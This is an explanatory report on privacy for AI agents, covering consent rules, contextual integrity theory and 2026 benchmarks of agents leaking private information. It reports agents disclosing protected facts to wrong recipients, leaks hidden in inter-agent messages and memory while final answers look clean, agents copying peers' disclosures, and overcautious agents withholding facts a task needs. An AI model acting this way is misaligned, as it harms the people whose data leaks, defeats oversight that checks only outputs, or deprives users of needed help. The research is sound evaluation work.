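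Her consent form must identify the information, the recipient and the purpose, explain her right to revoke consent, and give an expiry date or event. When the clinic sends the dates, it must attach a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope, along with a notice that federal law restricts further use and disclosure. The shortest permitted wording of the notice is "42 CFR part 2 prohibits unauthorized use or disclosure of these records." The health department introduced a short notice in 2018 to fit the 80-character text fields in many electronic record systems.

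For many recipients outside the health system, the restrictions apply because the notice came with the record. The personnel department would therefore be bound by Priya's terms in a way that the outside firm in the European example is not. The notice is close to a permission record, but it is written for people to read, and a summary could leave it out.

The current version comes from a February 2024 rule that took effect that April and gave organisations until 16 February 2026 to comply. The rule added the duty to attach the consent or explain its scope. It also loosened the limits within health care, where handling these records separately had made care harder to coordinate. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health-care operations. Hospitals and insurers that receive records under that consent may generally pass them on under HIPAA, the general US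 health-privacy rules, and need not store them separately. They still may not use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order.

Part 2 applies narrowly. If Priya tells Sam about the clinic herself, its rules do not bind him, because he received no record from the clinic.

### What regulators said about agents in 2026

In *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, published in January, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The new risks it lists include purposes set too broadly so that an agent can take on open-ended tasks, unintended inference of sensitive data, and difficulty working out who is the controller and who is the processor. Its examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they do not need and systems with no means of controlling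 further sharing. The rota agent would have the second flaw if nothing stopped it from sending the dates to the outside firm.

The report sets no new rules and, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy points out, expressly says that it is not guidance. In its announcement, the ICO (2026) promised to monitor the technology through the year and to work with developers on what the law requires of them.

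Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU, went further on one issue. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) notes that people who message someone with an AI agent probably do not know the agent can read their messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. The regulator told them this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. If Priya emails Sam about her surgery, this protects her only against training on her email. The statement does not settle when Sam's agent may read her email to help him, which is the more common case.

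The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data-protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its meeting in Brussels from 16 to 19 November, according to *AI and Education*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL. Such resolutions can guide national authorities but do not bind companies. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, published its own guidance on agents in August.

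### Can an agent consent for someone?

People may want their agents to handle privacy choices too. *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Minssen, September 2026) argues that autonomous agents challenge the assumptions about consent and purpose that data-protection laws depend on. Asking the user each time would formally preserve consent, but few people would keep reading the requests. In an article by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic discusses agents that ask for approval every 15 or 20 seconds, and suggests always asking about high-risk actions and letting users adjust the rest.

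The case for consent through an agent starts from the GDPR's preamble, which accepts that people can consent by choosing technical settings. Nothing in the GDPR's definition of consent requires them to choose those settings themselves. If Priya decides that a named clinic may send her dates to a named insurer for one claim, her agent can deliver that decision much as an email would. India's 2023 data-protection act goes further by providing for registered "consent managers", through which people can give, review and withdraw consent.

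Consent is harder to establish when the agent makes the decision. Consent has to be specific and informed, and a general instruction such as "share what's needed to get a good price" doesn't cover a company that Priya has never heard of. A model's prediction of her wishes, however accurate, is hardly an indication of them from her. This objection is stronger for health data, where consent must be explicit. The company also has to prove that she consented, and a log showing that her agent clicked "accept" doesn't prove that she had decided anything.

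Refusal is easier to delegate than consent. A company that needs consent must already treat silence as a no, and Article 21(5) of the GDPR lets people use automated means, which can include browser opt-out signals, to object to some uses of their data. A mistaken refusal is also less harmful, since it may lose Priya a discount that she can ask for again, whereas a mistaken acceptance may release information that nobody can take back.

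Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, expect consumers to use agents mainly to turn down objectionable privacy terms automatically. They write about US contract law, but two dangers they identify would also apply elsewhere. Companies that profit from data could supply lenient agents and rank stricter ones lower in their app stores. People might also instruct even a loyal agent to trade away their privacy for little in return, for instance by letting a bank's app follow their activity in other apps for a small one-off discount. Each customer might find the bargain reasonable, but the bank's combined view of all its customers could be worth far more than the discounts.

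A workable rule would let an agent refuse consent based on general instructions, but give consent only when the person has already approved the specific recipient, purpose and data. Even that rule would cover only the agent's own user, so Sam's assistant could not consent for Priya, who never authorised it to act for her. If Priya had her own agent, it could refuse on her behalf, but only if the rota agent knew about it and asked.

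## When is sharing appropriate if no one stated a limit?

Priya named Sam and the planner, but she said nothing about the outside firm. Most people state fewer limits than she did, because they expect others to know what is appropriate to share. Patients, for example, don't ask surgeons to keep their operations out of the newspapers. The law partly fills this gap by relying on what the subject could reasonably expect, but it doesn't settle where those expectations come from.

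Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's influential theory of contextual integrity, sharing is appropriate when it follows the norms of the social setting the information came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) started from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards of justice. She used it to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have hidden nothing. Nissenbaum (2007) presented the theory as a way to evaluate transfers of information and explain why some provoke an outcry, rather than as a full definition of privacy.

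Older definitions of privacy offer simpler tests. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote two of them. Charles Fried, like Westin, defined privacy as control over personal information, while Ruth Gavison defined it as a limit on other people's access to us. Priya loses some privacy under Fried's definition when Sam tells a paramedic about her operation without asking her. Under Gavison's, she loses a little even when the planner learns her dates with her permission. Neither transfer necessarily violates her privacy under contextual integrity, because both follow norms that most people accept.

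### The five parts of a flow

A flow is a transfer of information from one party to another. The 2004 article judged flows by two kinds of norm, one for which information suits a setting and one for how it may travel. Later versions of the theory, including Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, describe every flow by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject
- the type of information
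- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves

A norm has to cover all five. "Health information is private" is too vague to apply. Taken literally, it would stop Priya's surgeon from writing to Priya's doctor.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), a group that includes Nissenbaum, contrast the confidentiality people expect from a doctor with the reciprocity they expect from a friend. Sam might tell Priya about his own operation after hearing about hers, but her surgeon isn't expected to do the same. Consent is another transmission principle, and it applies when Sam gives the planner the dates because Priya said he could. Need applies to the paramedic, and legal duty applies when the payroll department reports her earnings to the tax authority, whether she agrees or not.

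Some flows are therefore appropriate without consent, but consent doesn't make every flow appropriate. If an employer makes every recruit sign over their full medical history, Priya may sign because she needs the job, but the demand still breaks the norms of hiring. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum made a similar case against website privacy notices, which people neither read nor understand. She argued that each setting needs substantive norms that limit what a site may collect and share, regardless of what its users agree to.

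Suppose Priya had told Sam about the surgery and the dates but set no limits. The table shows how well three flows fit ordinary office norms.

| Parameter | Dates to the rota agent | Reason to the rota agent | Dates to the outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sam's assistant, for Sam: fits | Sam's assistant, for Sam: fits | Rota agent, for the planner: fits |
| Recipient | Rota agent, for the planner: fits | Rota agent, for the planner: doubtful | Booking agent, for the firm: doubtful |
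| Subject | Priya, a colleague: fits | Priya, a colleague: fits | Priya, a colleague: fits |
| Information type | Dates of absence: fits | Health: does not fit | Dates of absence: fits |
| Transmission principle | Need, to arrange cover: fits | None, since cover doesn't depend on it: does not fit | Need, to move a visit, though the exact dates may be unnecessary: doubtful |
| Result | Appropriate | Breach | Unsettled |

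It is unclear whether the message to the outside firm is appropriate, because clients often learn when someone is away. Priya might set up an automatic reply that gives the dates of her absence. But she would be the sender and could choose the wording, so her reply would be a different information flow from the rota agent's message.

Stated limits also fit this scheme, as transmission principles. In the original story, Priya allowed no sharing beyond the planner, so sending her dates to the firm is a breach even if most offices would permit it.

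### Norms as logical rules

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and a colleague (2006) turned part of the theory into a logic that a computer can check. They model the world as a history of messages between agents, which in their paper include people and organisations. Agents hold roles, such as planner or client, and each role belongs to a context. A message contains pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as Priya and her absence dates. Recipients add these pairs to what they know, and agents can send only what they know or can work out.

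Norms in this model are positive or negative. A positive norm permits a message if certain conditions are met, and a negative norm forbids a message unless its conditions are met. A message complies if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm, so a message that no positive norm permits does not comply.

The rule that the rota agent may pass on the dates only if Priya allowed it earlier is a negative norm. It applies whenever a sender p₁ sends a recipient p₂ a message that contains attribute t of subject q. In a lightly simplified form of their notation, it runs:

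```
inrole(p₁, rota-agent) ∧ inrole(q, colleague) ∧ (t ∈ absence-dates)
      →  ◇⁻ ∃s. send(q, s, allow(p₂, t))
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", the arrow means "only if", ◇⁻ means "at some earlier time", and ∃s means "there is someone, s". The formula means that the rota agent may send a colleague's dates of absence to a recipient only if the colleague had earlier told someone that this recipient may have them.

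Priya told Sam that the planner may have the dates, so sending them to the planner satisfies the rule. She never told anyone that the outside firm may have them, so sending them to the firm breaks it. To let Priya change her mind, the right-hand side can use another operator, "since", to require that she has given permission and has not withdrawn it since.

Conditions can also concern the future. The lecture slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* give an example from US financial law: a bank that shares customers' private information with an unaffiliated company must notify them either before or after it does so. If the bank hasn't yet notified them when it shares the information, a check at that point can't establish whether it will, so the software has to record the outstanding duty. The software should also check whether anyone can still carry out that duty, since a message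 may break no rule when it is sent but create a duty that another rule forbids. Barth and colleagues showed that standard procedures for temporal logic can answer questions of this kind, and that their language can express many of the privacy notions in three US laws on health, children's and financial data.

This precision is useful, but it depends on information that agents often lack. The rule about Priya's dates refers to the whole message history, but the rota agent sees only its own messages, and Priya's spoken permission may not be logged anywhere. Software also has to convert ordinary sentences into subject-attribute pairs. "Priya will be back on her feet by April" hints at both her dates and her health, and a language model that classifies it may miss one. The logic covers sending information, but not using or deleting it later. Recipients never forget anything in the 2006 model,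 so the logic can't directly express "keep the dates only until 28 March".

The logic also doesn't determine whether a norm is good. Someone has to supply the norms, and the software applies them whether or not they are good.

### Judging a flow that has no norm

One way to find norms is to ask people. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues proposed translating users' privacy expectations into rules that a system can use to check flows, written in Datalog, a logic-based programming language. This should work for familiar cases, such as a colleague telling the planner about an absence. It works less well for flows that few people have thought about, such as one company's agent writing to another's.

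Nissenbaum's method for judging new practices has two stages, which the law professor Mihailis Diamantis sets out in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025). The first is to find an older setting with similar people and information, and compare the new flow with that setting's norms. If the flow follows them, it is appropriate. Otherwise it is suspect, and in the second stage it is judged by general moral and political values, such as autonomy, equality and security, and by the purposes of the setting. Established norms are favored by default, but a new practice can be justified if it serves these values and purposes better.

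Nissenbaum, for example, compared web search with research in a public library. A library that gave outsiders a reader's borrowing history would probably break its norms, so a search company that shares people's search histories starts out suspect. Diamantis imagines that the company might still pass the second stage if it shared histories only to connect people with relevant experts, because it could argue that the sharing advanced their research.

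The same steps apply to the rota agent's message to the outside firm. The closest older practice is probably a phone call between two secretaries, in which the caller says the visit has to move and offers other days. A message that reads "Priya is away until 28 March" differs by giving an exact date that the firm's system can store indefinitely. Including the date may save a second exchange if the first new day offered doesn't suit. But it also puts her absence into records she has probably never heard of, and a series of such messages could reveal a course of treatment. The older norm still applies because the agent can move the visit without giving her dates.

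This result depends on what the message is compared with, though. Someone who compared it with an automatic out-of-office reply would consider an exact date normal.

### Norms that are unjust or disputed

Some established norms deserve no respect. Suppose managers in Priya's office have always told one another which employees are trying to have children. An agent that passed this on would follow the office's norms. Diamantis cites a critique by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the particular concerns of vulnerable people.

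Nissenbaum replies that adequate reasons can override the presumption in favour of existing practice. The managers' custom fails because it exposes employees to discrimination and does nothing for the work of the office. This is a good answer for a person who has stopped to examine the custom, but it helps less with an agent that learns norms from years of office email, because a flow that matches the custom never looks suspect and so never reaches the second stage. People therefore need to review the norms before an agent applies them.

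Diamantis worries instead about norms that the parties dispute. He imagines a neutral judge applying contextual integrity to a case between a technology company and an individual. The theory lists many values for the judge to balance but doesn't rank them. The judge must also decide what the setting is. Nissenbaum treats people who use a search engine as researchers, but the company could call them customers, or even products it sells to advertisers. Website owners and advertisers may describe them in yet other ways.

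Diamantis expects companies to win this kind of argument over time, because they have more money and go to court more often. Their victories also last longer than their opponents', because a company that loses can bring back the practice in a slightly different form, while a practice that survives in court can come to seem normal to judges in the next case. He does not defend another theory, and he concedes that the alternatives may be worse. A consent rule, for instance, would give the judge a clearer answer but would also forbid the disclosure to the paramedic.

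Nissenbaum gives a partial answer in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), which discusses "respect for context", a principle in a privacy bill of rights that the Obama White House had proposed. She argues that the context should be a social domain with its own purposes, such as health care or education, rather than a technology, an industry or a company's business model. A bank that moves online would then still be bound by the norms of banking. This limits what a company can claim, but the domain can still be unclear, since a web search for "knee surgery" might belong to research, medicine or shopping.

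The theory's supporters acknowledge some of this gap. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a progress report on their research, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) say they made headway on how a context's purpose makes its norms legitimate. They also found that more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

Part of Diamantis's argument applies to AI agents as well as courts. A company that sells an assistant can influence which norms it follows for millions of users, and if assistants routinely include exact dates, people may come to expect them. Agents can also pick up habits from one another. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports that agents in a simulated social network were at least five times as likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. Disclosure may become common this way, but that doesn't make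 it appropriate to share Priya's information.

An organisation has an easier task than the judge, however, because it doesn't have to let software settle every dispute. It can write down norms for common cases, have the people affected comment on them, and send the rest to a person. Many failures also involve norms that few people would dispute. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test that counts a disclosure as wrong only if a language model rates it as inappropriate from each of three viewpoints, including that of someone relaxed about privacy. The agents they tested still leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, although the instructions were designed to make leaks more likely.

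### Overlapping settings and chains of agents

Sam is Priya's colleague and perhaps also her friend. As a friend, he might talk about her recovery with someone close to both of them, but as a colleague he should not mention it. His assistant may keep a single memory for both roles. Researchers at KU Leuven list the norms of mixed contexts among the problems they had applying the theory to AI.

A simple rule is to share only what both settings allow. That protects Priya when Sam organises the get-well card, but it can be too strict. An occupational-health nurse works in both medicine and the office, and a rule that kept all health information from colleagues would stop Priya from getting the nurse's help. These nurses have a better norm. They tell the manager what work an employee can do but not the diagnosis. That compromise took time to develop, and AI agents have few equivalents so far.

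The KU Leuven researchers also ask whether it is inappropriate to substitute a permitted fact for a forbidden one. An agent does something similar if it avoids the word "surgery" but tells the planner that Priya's calendar shows a hospital ward. The sensible approach is to judge a message by what its recipient can readily infer, but a computer doing this has to estimate what the recipient already knows.

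Chains of agents are harder to judge. In Priya's case, Sam's briefing is like a note in a diary, the handoff is like a memo to the planner, and the message to the firm is like a phone call, but together they carry a private remark into another company's database, and no familiar practice covers the whole route. The companies that run the agents may also hold copies, which the table above omits. It seems safest to judge each step and the whole route from Priya to the final holder, and to count any company that can read or keep the information as a recipient.

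Jenkins and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity for agents. One instruction can lead an agent to act in several services at once, so its designers may not know in advance which settings it will enter. Agents also help shape the settings in which norms are meant to apply. Some researchers think the basic idea is still sound and only its application needs to change. Jenkins and colleagues themselves call for new concepts and engineering methods.

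*Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 2026 technical report listed by Google Research, extends the theory from the transfer of information to actions in general. Its roughly fifty authors, including Nissenbaum, argue that highly capable, general-purpose agents challenge accepted principles for building secure and private systems. They also argue that agents can act appropriately only if their behaviour complies with society's norms and expectations, so engineers should design agents to understand those norms. The report sets out open research problems rather than a finished method.

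Conseca, a related proposal on the same Google Research page, explains why this matters more for agents than for earlier software. Most earlier programs could do only a few things in a few settings, so hand-written rules and requests for confirmation were good enough. Whether a general assistant should delete an email, for example, depends on what the email contains, why the user wants it gone and whether the account is for work. Conseca generates a security policy for each task that a person can check.

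For the client visit, such a policy might let the rota agent write only to the firm's booking address, propose days in April and quote the booking reference, but forbid it to share names, absence dates or health information. The planner could read the policy in a few seconds, and nobody would first have to settle the norms for every chain of agents. But the policy would still depend on the information the system had when it wrote the rules. If the system used only the planner's request and mailbox, it might let the agent send Priya's dates, because neither would contain her instruction to Sam.

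## How well do current agents judge what they may share?

An agent with no permission record and no written policy for its task must infer from context what it may share. Researchers tested this many times in 2026, mostly with ordinary requests and no attacker, and every model leaked information at least sometimes. Agents are fairly good at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting, such as a card number. They do much worse when an ordinary fact must be kept from a particular person.

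These tests build on ConfAIde, which examined whether language models understand who should know what. It found leaks in up to 57% of cases, according to *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026). PrivacyLens (2024) then had models act, for instance by sending a message, and found frequent privacy violations even though the models had done well when only answering questions. Both tested one model with one recipient at a time. Newer tests use agents that search several applications, serve several people or talk to other agents, and many of these agents keep a memory.

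### Office tasks across several applications

AgentCIScope, the test by Guo and colleagues that uses three privacy viewpoints, gives agents routine jobs in applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks her agent to email a hiring manager about each candidate's status. Her files include a background-check note that one applicant has a criminal record for a 2017 misdemeanour. The manager may be told the applicant's status and qualifications but doesn't need the note. An agent running GPT-6 Astra put it in the email anyway.

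Each of the 936 tasks comes with a list of protected facts that the agent never sees, so it has to infer what it may share. The agent can always finish the task without these facts, so it never has to choose between being useful and being discreet.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a framework (the software that runs the model as an agent). They counted a task as leaking if at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have it. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework had the lowest leak rate, 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework had the highest, 94.4%. The framework made a difference, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw. Completion rates did not predict leak rates. Every combination completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, and the one that leaked most often completed 99.0%.

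The results also varied between runs. When Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code attempted each task five times rather than once, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. An agent that keeps a fact private in one run may share it in another, so a single run without a leak is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Leak rates varied widely with the kind of information. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit-card information. They also leaked medical details less often than everyday facts. This is a problem for Priya, because her dates look like ordinary scheduling information. An agent is more likely to recognise that her surgery is private than to guess that the dates must go no further than the planner.

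These rates, including the 32.5%, are shares of difficult cases and do not show how often agents leak in normal use. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing or for the source's exact wording. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. Comparisons between agents are more informative, although selecting tasks this way may make models that share GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses look worse.

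### Several people sharing one system

Maya's agent worked for her alone. In many organisations, a team will share agents and perhaps a memory, so information can reach the wrong colleague even if no outsider sees it. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 scenarios built around workplace decisions such as assigning tasks or discharging a hospital patient.

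Two annotations on each fact in a scenario show whether it is appropriate for the task and which users may know it. For example, Priya's dates are appropriate for arranging cover but off limits to most of her colleagues, while Sam is allowed to know the reason for her absence even though it does not belong in the timetable. The agents received a strong general instruction to protect privacy but did not see the annotations, so they had to infer the specific limits.

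Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent serves all users and sees all their information. In the other two, each user has an agent that sees only that user's information, and the agents communicate either through a coordinator or directly. The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.1. A fact counts as leaked if it leaked in at least one of three runs.

| Arrangement | Unfit facts leaked | Restricted facts that reached a wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Decisions correct |
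|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 40.3% | 100% by design | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Agent per user, with coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Agent per user, direct messages | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

The other seven models followed broadly the same pattern. Dividing up the information reduced leaks, but largely because agents passed on less information overall, including information the task needed. Across all models and arrangements, between 79.6% and 100% of runs either leaked something or missed a needed fact. This standard is strict, since one slip fails the whole run, but a single leak, such as an employee's diagnosis reaching the wrong colleague, can harm someone even if the agent handles everything else correctly.

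The agents rarely leaked personal facts that were irrelevant to the task. In the single-agent arrangement, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked only 0.2% of them. It leaked 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but should not have affected it, and 35.7% of private details attached to useful information. In one of the paper's examples of an attached detail, which is close to Priya's case, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

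When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents both private and shared memory, the agents gathered more of the facts they needed, and their messages leaked fewer facts that were unfit to share. But the rate at which restricted facts reached the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%. The agents had less need to ask one another questions because the answers were already in the shared memory, which everyone could read.

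### Speaking to a group

A reply in a group chat has to suit everyone who will read it. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) generated 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20. The assistant's notes mix private facts with useful preferences. For example, they might include that its user has a chronic illness and wants to avoid extra work. If a colleague asks about the user taking on a project, the assistant should mention only the wish to avoid extra work.

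In the main test, nobody stated a limit on sharing, and any disclosure of the private fact counted as a leak. GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.1%, and five smaller open-weight models in 58% to 69%. Organisations often choose such open-weight models because running them on their own machines keeps data in-house, but this does not prevent a model from disclosing private information to the rest of the team.

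A second experiment measured the effect of the audience, and this time the researchers told the assistant who should not receive the sensitive information. In one version, they told it that only the person who asked would see the reply, and that its user did not want to discuss the sensitive matter with that person. In the other, the whole group would see the reply, and a note named the members who should not learn the information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of the one-to-one conversations and 26.7% of the group ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked in 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group, with Llama 3.1 8B the only exception.

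Ruzzetti and colleagues then looked for the causes of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was present, who already knew the secret and whether the group should hear it. The Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation, but the strongest models rarely did. When the strongest models leaked a secret, they usually either answered a question about the group as a whole incorrectly or answered every question correctly. In the latter cases, the model could apparently judge that the information should stay private but still disclosed it.

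### Longer conversations and talkative peers

Agents that talk to each other have more than one chance to disclose something. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 combinations of a sender, a receiver and a task, such as an assistant negotiating with its user's landlord. Each sender had a profile with an average of 147 personal facts and had to infer from the task which ones the receiver should learn. The study tested seven open-weight models as senders and measured the share of inappropriate facts that each disclosed in full.

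Without any privacy instruction, the leak rate for Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers, tripled from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn ones. The rate for a larger Qwen model hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1%. Length evidently increases the risk for some models, but three models are too few to establish a general rule. Most senders leaked at the highest rate in the first turn or two, so later turns add less to the total.

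The percentages look small beside those from the other tests because they count facts instead of conversations. If 100 of a person's 147 facts were off limits, for example, a rate of 4.9% would mean about five disclosures in one conversation.

The two smallest Qwen models shared about 40% of the facts their tasks needed and leaked about 4% of those they should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B leaked less than 1%, but it shared only about a quarter of the needed facts. Models that reason before answering leaked slightly more than similar models that do not. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable current systems leak more. Their evidence supports this for the open-weight models they tested, but Guo and colleagues found that some of the most capable commercial models leaked least.

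What an agent discloses can also depend on what other agents have just written. Priyanshu and colleagues gave 2,533 agents a private profile of a fictional user and let them post on a simulated forum for 25 simulated days. Replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time when they followed a reply that leaked, and 1.6% when they followed one that didn't.

Imitation may not explain the whole eightfold difference, because leak rates also vary by community. More than 16% of posts leaked in the community for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. In a thread where everyone introduces themselves, one leaking reply will follow another even if no agent copies the others, and a comparison with the forum's overall rate does not rule out this explanation. The judge also saw each post without the surrounding thread, and Priyanshu and colleagues call their leak rates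 an upper bound.

Seven models also ran one at a time in frozen copies of the forum, most of which contained planted posts that disclosed private details. Some agents were explicitly instructed not to reveal private information. The effect of this instruction varied by model. It reduced GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

### Leaks that the final answer hides

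Checking only an agent's final output misses many leaks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

The test has 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and business, in which a coordinating agent gives parts of a job to others. Whether a fact is off limits depends on whether the task requires it, not on anyone's stated wishes. Over 4,979 runs with five models, final answers leaked off-limits facts in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory had leaked. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final answers, more than teams did, so an audit of final answers alone would have made the teams look safer.

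This definition of a leak is strict. Few patients would feel wronged if two agents inside one hospital exchanged a diagnosis that neither needed and nobody read or kept the message. But companies often log such messages, and the receiving agent may save what it reads. The test used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. But Gupta and colleagues found that, with much newer models, leaks can move from messages into memory, where a check on final answers would not catch them either.

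In Priya's case, the handoff from Sam's assistant to the rota agent is one of these internal messages. The planner might see only the timetable, while the rota agent's memory contains the reason for her absence.

### When a missing fact decides the answer

Some errors come from missing information rather than poor judgement. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent who asks an assistant to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack. The message is appropriate if the coworker is looking after the client while the insurance agent is on leave, but not if the coworker is a friend who wants to gossip, and the request is worded the same either way.

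In one example, a model approved a message because it considered direct messages between coworkers secure. The right answer was no, which becomes clear once the example adds that the client did not agree to the sharing. The original description already specified all five parameters of contextual integrity, but one of them, "reply to a direct message", described how the information would travel without saying whether anyone had allowed it.

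Yi and colleagues built a framework called Camber to find such gaps. It examines the reasons a model gives for its judgements, identifies what the model had to assume, and tests whether supplying that information improves its judgements. According to *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, the best additions raised precision by up to 13.3%. Without the added information, just rewording the prompt changed a standard accuracy score by 20%. Models were especially poor at recognising when sharing was appropriate, and human annotators were also unsure about those scenarios.

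This result affects how to read the other tests. A better model may predict more accurately what most clients would want, but it cannot account for a particular client's refusal unless somebody includes that refusal in its input.

### How far to trust the numbers

All these studies use invented people and files, and language models wrote much of the material. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real deployment. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes each built working environments for 12 ordinary tasks, including onboarding new staff and handling refunds. Some limits were explicit, such as one task's written guidelines on what each of two outside partners could learn about an important customer.

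The three models tested, which the report does not name, met every correctness and safety requirement in 15.0% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. One model handled data safely throughout in at least 98% of runs on the Singaporean tasks, but in only 53% to 60% on the Korean ones. An organisation that tried an agent on a few of its own tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how safely it handles data.

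Language models also did most of the scoring. In a sample of 50 tasks, the judge used by Guo and colleagues agreed with a human on 92% of decisions about whether a task had leaked information. That is good enough to distinguish a rate of 32.5% from one of 94.4%, but it would be rash to rely on a model judge for differences as small as the 0.4 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues report between reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same Qwen models.

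Disagreement about norms is harder to deal with, because a better judge would not remove it. *Say Something Else* (2026) points out that people often disagree about what violates privacy, depending on their experiences and preferences. In Gupta and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what information was fit for a task and 80.6% of the labels for who could know it. The annotator who checked AgentCIScope thought that hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. Agents leaked personal preferences more than any other category, and some of those leaks may be harmless or even welcome.

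*Position* (2025) argues that researchers apply contextual integrity inadequately to language models. It stresses the theory's second stage, in which a flow of information that breaks a norm may still be justified. A test with one fixed answer per fact is poorly suited to that stage.

An agent can score well on privacy by saying very little. With the strictest privacy instruction in Ruzzetti and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's leaks fell from 49.0% to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers also fell, from 82.0% to 65.8%. Filters can also block useful information. The better of the two that Gupta and colleagues tried in the single-agent arrangement reduced leaks of unfit facts to about 6%, but let through only 77.9% of the needed facts, compared with 97.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a filter. Withholding a needed fact, such as an allergy or a deadline, can do more harm than a leak.

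Training may improve this trade-off. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) used about 700 synthetic examples to train models to reason about what a task requires. The training reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks. But the approach does not always carry over. In Gupta and colleagues' single-agent test, a small model that other researchers had trained for contextual privacy leaked 76.2% of unfit facts, about three times the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol.

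### What a permission record would change

A permission record would help most when the agent lacks a fact. It could show the insurance agent's assistant that the client refused, or show the rota agent that an ordinary-looking date may go only to the planner. It could also lead agents to share more. If the client had agreed, the record would let the assistant reply to the coworker without guessing or asking again.

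Records would also make it easier to check recipients. Software can compare the members of a group chat with the people a record allows, which is more reliable than having a small model track who is present. It can run the same check before an agent writes to shared memory or messages another agent, to catch leaks that never appear in a final answer.

A check on what an agent shares has to sit outside the model, because an agent that only reads a consent record may fail to follow it. Ruzzetti and colleagues told GPT-5.5 who should not learn a secret, and it still leaked the secret in more than a quarter of group conversations. YS and colleagues gave every agent in their workplace scenarios a list of what it could and could not share. GPT-4o still committed critical privacy violations at a rate of 9.9%, which fell to 2.7% when a prompt made it reason about what the other agents knew. The best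 model, GPT-5, scored 62% overall, but that score also covers how well agents share useful facts and ask for missing ones, so the remaining 38% is not a leak rate.

Even an enforced record works only if the system has separated the facts it may share from those it may not. In one set of tasks, Gupta and colleagues attached a privacy cue to each fact and supplied a version of the useful facts without the private details, and leaks fell substantially. They call this an idealised condition because somebody has to know in advance which facts can be used and in what form. In Priya's case, Sam knows because she told him. But if his assistant has stored the dates and the reason in one sentence, a model still has to separate them before the planner can receive anything useful.

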